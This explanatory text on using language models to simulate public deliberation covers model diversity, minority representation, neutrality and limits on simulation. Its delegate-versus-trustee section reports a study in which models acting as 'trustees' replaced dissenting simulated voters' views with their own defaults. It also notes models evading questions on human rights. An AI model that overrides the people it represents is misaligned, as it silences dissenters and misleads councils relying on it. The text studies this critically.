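| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
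| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |

The average number of votes for the most popular option fell from about 5.6 with a single model to 4.5 with seven models on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. This changed the outcome on housing. Public housing won 23 of the 25 single-model deliberations but 12 of the 35 with seven models, where rent control won 15, looser zoning won 3 and 5 were tied. On child welfare, intensive family support won all 25 single-model deliberations and still won 32 of the 35 with seven models.

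Intensive support offered families more resources than the alternatives, but describing the options more evenly made almost no difference. Sela concludes that the debate itself produced the remaining agreement. The experiment cannot establish this because the evaluators always read a debate before ranking, so all seven models might have preferred family support from the start.

The last column of the table shows the results of an attempt to give more weight to evaluators that reasoned from their assigned values. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, read each evaluator's reasons without seeing its ranking and scored their coherence with the assigned value from 0 to 1. Sela then multiplied each evaluator's ranking points by its score. This reduced concentration on child welfare, because the evaluators with the lowest scores mostly belonged to the majority. It increased concentration somewhat on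 housing, because the two evaluators with the highest scores usually both favoured looser zoning. The weighting also changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing deliberations.

Weighting by coherence can penalize a view because the arguments for it came from a weak model. Sela recommends reporting results with and without the weights.

Three earlier designs failed. In the first, mentioned earlier, evaluators switched to whichever option had not been criticized. The second showed each evaluator only the criticisms from a perspective opposed to its own, but a single relevant counterargument still made it abandon its position. The third asked evaluators to check their own reasoning against their assigned value, and none changed its vote in ten test runs. The final design keeps the evaluators apart because these small models either held their position or gave it up completely.

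### Whether models disagree as people do

Sela's results show that mixed models disagree more, but a panel can disagree without representing anyone. The mixed housing panel's first-choice concentration was 22.9%, lower than the average of about 29% that would result if seven evaluators chose among three options at random.

Sela's evaluators did not choose at random. The pragmatist, for example, picked public housing in 91% of the mixed deliberations. But each model always played the same role, so the experiment cannot show whether that preference came from pragmatism or from the model. Three evaluators were assigned the same value, security, but behaved differently. On child welfare, one consistently voted for established methods, while another often drifted into arguing about performance. Sela counts this as evidence that mixing models creates variety, but the variety could not have come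 from the assigned value, which is a concern if the evaluators are meant to simulate the public. The study also did not compare the evaluators with real people who hold those values.

Other research suggests that different models make many of the same mistakes about the public. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had sixteen models estimate the answers to 961 survey questions. They expressed each model's accuracy as the number of real respondents, sampled at random, who would give the same average squared error. A sample of r people has an average squared error of V/r, where V is the average variance of one person's answer, so a model with an average squared error of G is worth V/G respondents.

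The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23. On a question that splits people 60/40, a sample of that size typically misses by about 10 points. If the models' errors had been unrelated, all sixteen together would have been worth 207 respondents, but even with the best weights they were worth only 25. The reason is the correlation ρ between their errors. Averaging two equally accurate models multiplies their worth by

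2 / (1 + ρ).

Adding a second model doubles the effective number of independent estimates if the two models' errors are unrelated, but increases it by only 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between two leading models is therefore poor evidence that either is right. Estimating percentages differs from taking sides in a debate, but the models in a mixed panel could argue vigorously and still all overlook the same minority.

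The evidence on the models' wording is similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models' answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objected that such figures mean little without a human baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes one. It reported a similarity of 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and about 0.66 between answers from different people. On these figures, using different models closes roughly half of the gap in variety between a single model and different people.

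Some evidence does favour mixing models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), thirteen models labelled texts for social science research and disagreed with one another much more on the texts that divided human readers. Disagreement between models may therefore help a designer notice that a question is contested, but it does not show how many people are on each side or what their reasons are. Mixed models can also help find correct answers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that discussion made groups of three different models more accurate, and suggests that three copies of one model would not improve in the same way.

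For matching public opinion, real data help more than additional models. In tests on weekly American polls, adding twelve other models to the best one improved accuracy as much as polling 1.5 more people would. Showing the best model the real results of three other questions from the same survey was equivalent to 7 more respondents, and showing it half the survey was equivalent to 19. Real data helped even more with estimates for demographic and political groups. The best model alone was as accurate as a poll of 27 group members, and using the whole public's answer as the group's was as accurate as a poll of 15. When Bang and colleagues put the public's answer in the prompt, the model was as accurate as a poll of 163. On a 60/40 question, that reduces the typical error for the group from about 9 points to 4. A short real poll could therefore provide much better opening positions for a debate,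 although nobody has tested whether it improves the speeches.

### Checks before trusting a panel

A designer can run most of the following checks in an afternoon, and should decide beforehand which results would rule the panel out.

1. Ask the personas privately about several issues on which real survey data exist, and compare the answers group by group. Repeat this with no persona and with a single demographic trait. If the full profiles do no better, the extra detail is only decoration.
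2. Count how many personas should hold each known minority view and how many express it in their first speech. The second number is the one to use when calculating how many seats the panel needs.
3. Run every agent alone for the same number of rounds. Any change that also occurs in isolation is not a result of the debate.
4. On a mixed panel, swap the models between roles. If the votes move with the models and not with the assigned values, the panel is showing differences between companies' products.
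5. Do not mistake a stable result for an accurate one. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), averaging twenty estimates from a model instead of using one changed the average error by only 0.2 points, because the model made nearly the same mistake every time.
6. Plant an objection. Give one persona a specific, unusual reason to oppose the policy, such as the blocked delivery street in the tram example, and see whether that reason appears in the final summary. If an objection that the designer wrote into the prompt disappears, the summary will probably miss the ones that nobody thought to include.

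## Which minority views to represent and who should speak for them

Even if a simulated panel is accurate, its designers still have to decide which views belong in the debate, how much room to give each, and whether a model should express them at all. Surveys can inform these decisions but can't settle them, because the answers depend on what is fair to the people the policy affects.

Suppose a town council proposes to require a coffin for every burial to protect the groundwater. Most residents already use coffins, so the rule would change almost nothing for them. But a religious community that makes up 3% of the town buries its dead in shrouds and considers this a duty.

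### Three standards of fair presence

A designer could give the community a share of the debate equal to its 3% share of the town. This is the right standard for forecasting a vote, but it leaves the community almost silent in a discussion. A random panel of twelve would include none of its members 69% of the time, and 3% of a two-hour meeting is less than four minutes.

Proportional shares also don't reflect how much the rule matters to each person, and neither did the raters' comparisons in the college-admissions example. If 60% of the other residents mildly favour the rule, it passes with 58% support no matter how strongly the community objects.

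Guaranteeing a minority community a minimum number of seats keeps it from being left out of the debate. For example, the community could be oversampled to fill two of the twelve seats. Two seats are better than one because its members may disagree. If a third of them would accept a coffin with an open base and the rest would not, a single member would represent only one view, while two randomly chosen members would differ 44% of the time.

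It is hard to decide which groups should be guaranteed a minimum number of seats. If every group with 3% of the population could claim two seats, six groups with 18% of the population would fill the panel, and the other 82% would have no seats. The designer therefore needs a reason to favour some groups. The obvious reason here is that the rule mainly affects this community, but families who drink from wells near the cemetery could dispute that by saying it affects them too.

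The remaining standard gives equal space to each argument, however many people hold it. If the debate concerns groundwater, cost, a common standard for everyone and religious duty, each gets a quarter of the summary. Poole-Dayan and colleagues score coverage both with and without weights for support. They added the weighted score for questions with many rare viewpoints, where covering all of them may be impractical. Suppose each of the four arguments is the main view of one group of residents. A summary that omitted religious duty would score 0.75 if all viewpoints counted equally but 0.97 if they were weighted by support, even though it left out the only people the coffin rule would require to change what they do.

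One weakness of equal space is that splitting an argument into several increases its share, just as splitting a demographic group did when groups were weighted equally. Equal space also permits false balance. If soil tests found that shrouds made no difference to the groundwater, the claim that they did would still get its full share.

Different stages of a debate can use different standards of representation, just as they can use different forms of pluralism. The vote can follow population shares, the panel can reserve seats for the people the rule affects most, and the summary can include each distinct argument.

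Even then, the community can lose the vote. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that strong public support would not make a discriminatory policy just. Neuman proposes asking whether a decision rests on principles that people could still defend if the groups' identities, interests and relative numbers changed. The council could imagine a town where the 97% of residents who use shrouds propose to ban coffins. If council members would object to that ban, they need a better reason for their own rule than the size of the majority behind it.

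### The test of reasonable views

A common way to decide which minority views belong in a debate is to include every reasonable view. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) trace this idea to the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that people in a liberal democracy will always have conflicting but reasonable views. They add that Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

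One can set out the case for such a test as follows:

1. A debate has limited room, so somebody has to choose among the views that people hold.
2. Some views do not deserve an equal place, because they call for cruelty to others or rest on claims that the evidence refutes.
3. People can recognize such views without first deciding which side of the debate is right.
4. A debate should therefore leave those views out and include the others.

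Most people would accept that a simulated debate has limited room and that some views are cruel or false. They disagree mostly about whether anyone can identify those views impartially.

Critics object that whoever decides which views are reasonable brings the dominant norm back in. A developer who finds religious duties irrational may class the community's objection as unreasonable and sincerely believe this is neutral. Neuman describes a similar criticism by the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who argued that ideals of impartiality can let dominant groups present their standpoint as universal. Neuman extends the point to language models, arguing that a model that constantly appeals to rights, inclusion and tolerance may reflect the professional norms of universities and technology companies. Those values may be defensible, but calling them unbiased makes one morality the standard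 for judging all others.

The definition behind Overton pluralism admits a view only if it has suggestive evidence or wide agreement, which can easily exclude a minority. Soil tests cannot show whether God requires a shroud, and the people who believe it are only 3% of the town. Read strictly, the definition leaves out the community that the rule mainly affects, though it would admit the same belief in a town where most people held it.

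Defenders of the test reply that a debate that excludes no views gives cruel and false ones the same standing as the rest. Suppose one resident wants to drive the community out of town and another believes that shroud burials spread plague. If all views had equal standing, the community's members would have to defend their right to live there before they could discuss burials. Fisher and colleagues call this kind of false balance "both-sidesism".

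This reply justifies excluding some views from the summary of arguments, but not excluding the people who hold them from the debate. If some residents want the community gone, the simulated residents should include them, because the council needs to know about the hostility. The summary can report that hostility without listing it among the reasons for a coffin rule. To keep the exclusions from following the dominant norm, the designer can publish the grounds for them before the debate and check whether those grounds would also exclude the same view if a large church held it.

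### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. If they are right, a designer cannot avoid these judgments by trying to be neutral. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political views reject. Moderation is also a political position, so choosing the middle of the spectrum is not neutral. Staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. If an agent declines to discuss the coffin rule, for example, the majority's case goes unanswered.

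Neutrality would also be impossible to confirm, since a system's consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know its makers' intentions. Even if developers could remove the leanings that a language model picks up from training text and raters, a model that is balanced on average could still be one-sided in a particular debate.

According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, aims and effects, and thought neutral effects were impossible. The council can adopt the coffin rule through a fair procedure and aim only at clean water, but the burden still falls almost entirely on one community.

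Some systems can still be less biased than others. Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality is a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse the question, avoid it by giving related information, set out all reasonable views, or label the answer's bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own leaning, or come with published information about its biases. The eighth approach is to have many systems with different leanings, so that users can compare them.

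Refusal and avoidance are useless in a simulated debate because its participants need to take sides. Publishing the biases takes little effort and suits a debate better. The designer can state which views the panel includes, who chose them, and which side the model takes when it has no persona.

Fisher and colleagues also concede that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the value of tolerance. It requires only that nobody justify a policy by claiming that one way of life is superior. The council could then defend its rule by pointing to the groundwater, but not by saying that coffins are more dignified.

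A test in the same paper suggests that a model can also treat too much as open to debate. The researchers wrote 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set out several views in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Both models are old, and the researchers acknowledge that their decision about the right response was subjective. But the declaration protects freedom of religion, and a model that presents this freedom as one opinion among several is taking the position that it is debatable.

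### Delegates and trustees

An agent that speaks for someone needs a rule for when the person's wishes and interests seem to conflict. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who do what their constituents want, from trustees, who follow their own judgment of what is best. Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of trustees in a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, telling them that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

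Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4o first wrote biographies of 100 varied American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be after a yes and after a no, on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the estimates for each option:

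U = Σ αᵗ u(t),

where u(t) is the estimate for period t, with t running from 0 to 5, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the future counts. The trustee chose the option with the higher total. A simpler version used one short-term and one long-term estimate.

Suppose a policy would give a voter 40 points in the first period and 60 in each later one, while rejecting it would give the voter 60 in the first period and 50 in each later one. With α = 1, the totals are 340 and 310, so the trustee votes yes. With α = 0.3, they are about 66 and 81, so the trustee votes no.

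On contested policies, such as immigration and universal health care, models matched their default answers more often when they voted as trustees who gave heavy weight to the long term than when they voted as delegates. The share of matching votes rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Average support for more immigration across the four models rose from 59% to 92%.

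The change was very uneven. The table gives the share of votes on contested policies that matched the model's default answer, averaged over the models.

| Simulated voters | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The trustee therefore changed the votes of the people who most disagreed with the model. In a simulated debate, this would produce over-alignment by design, because the model would replace dissenters' values with its own in the name of their interests. A trustee for the religious community might vote for the coffin rule because it decided that members would be happier avoiding a conflict with their neighbours.

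The case for trustees is stronger on questions with an expert consensus, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. Average support for cutting carbon emissions rose from 75% with delegates to nearly 100% with trustees. Among simulated Republicans, agreement with the experts across these questions rose from 68% to 87%. But every model's default answers already matched the expert consensus, so *From Delegates to Trustees* can't show whether the trustees reasoned well or again just followed the model's defaults. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted real votes or the trustees served real interests.

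For a simulation meant to show what people think, the delegate is the better choice. It can repeat a person's mistaken belief, and the summary can correct it. A strict delegate has difficulty only when the debate produces a new proposal on which the person has never expressed a view, such as the coffin with an open base. The agent then has to guess, and the summary should label its answer as a guess and recommend that the council ask the people concerned.

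### Surfacing arguments and displacing people

Even if a model represents a group faithfully, people may still question whether it should speak for the group at all. The argument in favour is that many real meetings leave people out, and a model can easily point out what those meetings are missing. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried this at a student assembly on making a university campus more sustainable. The 19 delegates had volunteered, and most already cared about the environment. A tool transcribed half an hour of their discussion, generated fictional people whom the decision might affect, and listed objections they might raise.

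Several of the invented people were local business owners who worried about costs. At least two of the four discussion groups then listed questions about small businesses for a panel of experts. Delegates said the tool raised perspectives they had not considered, although some found its questions too general. The study had no comparison group, so a human facilitator who asked "Who is missing?" might have done as well.

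One delegate warned that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for inviting the people themselves, and wanted it to list missing points instead of presenting them as a person's words. That seems right for the coffin rule. A note that some religions require burial in a shroud would prompt the council to contact the community, whereas a convincing speech by an invented member might make contacting it seem unnecessary.

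One objection to simulated speakers concerns their accuracy. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, groups of five agents discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies in 1,980 runs. Their discussions were about as respectful and well justified as human ones, but the groups started with only about a third of the diversity of human assemblies. The agents' views also moved further apart on average during discussion, while people's views usually move closer together. The study concludes that models can support human reasoning on such questions but should not count as deliberators in their own right.

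Better models might overcome those problems, but not the objection that nobody authorized the model to speak. *StereoTales* (2026) summarizes an argument that models cannot replace human participants, partly because they lack autonomy and cannot consent. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) describes work by William Agnew and colleagues, who found that proposals to replace research participants with models conflict with the values of representation and inclusion. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) examines when models can estimate a group's perspective better than human annotators can, but it accepts that statistical accuracy is not always enough and does not argue for replacing participation.

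The difference matters most when a debate reaches a compromise. Suppose a simulated member of the community accepts the coffin with an open base, and most real members would accept it too. The council has then predicted the community's response correctly, but it does not have the community's agreement. The members had no chance to ask for something in return, and they did not choose the simulated representative and cannot dismiss it.

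Models can also help people speak for themselves. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) recommends using models to simplify official language for migrants, elderly people and people with cognitive disabilities. Simpler language makes it easier for these groups to take part in a debate.

### Limits on what a simulation may decide

Two proposals concern where simulation should stop. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, base their proposal on the tendency of models to act as an "average persona". Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 14 compared the simulation with human data. All 14 checked whether the average was right, but only nine checked whether the answers varied as much as people's do, and seven of those nine found too little variation.

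They conclude that a simulation with the right average but too little variation can support claims about general patterns. Claims about exact percentages need more caution, and claims about what a particular individual would do are unreliable. If the average is also wrong, the simulation may be useless for learning about real people.

Even general patterns need care when they concern minority views, because the model tends to lose these views. If a simulated resident objects to the coffin rule on religious grounds, the council can investigate that possible objection, but if nobody objects, the council has almost no evidence that real residents would accept the rule.

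*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets limits, according to purpose, on when political parties may use simulated focus groups in place of small groups of real voters. It rules them out, however low the stakes, when a party wants to learn how people form and negotiate their political views. Simulated participants flatter, drift from their personas and suppress minority viewpoints, which ruins the interaction the party wants to observe.

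If a party only wants to compare messages or test how a plan might fail, whether simulated personas are enough depends on the risk. Simple prompted personas are acceptable for internal brainstorming. Decisions that the party can easily reverse require personas based on real data, with corrections from real people. Before a high-stakes step such as paid advertising, the party must also test the message on real people. The authors would ban some uses, including simulating a rival party's voters to design attacks on it and refining messages meant to keep people from voting.

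Under these rules, a council could use simulated residents to improve a leaflet about the coffin rule, but not to find out what burial in a shroud means to the community. The rules protect minorities less at the brainstorming stage than they appear to. If a simulation cuts five policy options to two and drops the one the minority would have preferred, the real people who join later never see that option. A safer rule would let simulations add options but not remove them.

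Novelli and colleagues also worry that with routine use, factions within an organization could keep commissioning simulations until one gave the result they wanted, and staff who seldom listen to real voters could lose the skill of interpreting them. They acknowledge that a party with no tradition of voter research might gain from a cheap substitute. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, told Karpas (2026) in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* that if leaders learn what the public thinks from AI and then repeat it to the public, people may come to see an artificial picture of themselves as real.

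### Who controls the portrayal

Rules on use still leave developers in control of how a model portrays a group. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that alignment tuning concentrates power because the companies that train models decide which views count as helpful and which as harmful. They think more diverse training data will not change this as long as the same companies decide how to use it. They cite an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped write principles for Anthropic's models. The public's principles overlapped little with the company's own, but the company adopted only one of them in its later models.

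One proposal is to give communities control over their own portrayal, with video game characters as the example. A community would train a small add-on to a shared model so that it spoke in ways the members recognized. The community could then license the add-on to game companies and withdraw it if a story misused it. The proposal cites the Māori, who developed data about themselves and license it on their own terms.

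For chatbots that advise voters, Peter and Devlin instead want public institutions or trusted third parties to oversee a single system that political parties and citizens help design. They prefer a single system because separate ones for each party could create echo chambers.

A simulated policy debate has features of both cases. The religious community has a good claim to control how its persona argues, and to withdraw it if the council treats the persona's speeches as the community's consent. But the community should not control the vote count or the other personas, since the result concerns the whole town.

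Under community control, minorities within the community can still go unrepresented. If its leaders train the persona, they may leave out the third of the members who would accept a coffin with an open base. Peter and Devlin would let such a subgroup train its own version, but they recognize that not every community has the time, money or expertise to do so. This community has only 300 members in a town of 10,000, so the council could invite them to a meeting instead. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, most people preferred taking part themselves to having an agent represent them.
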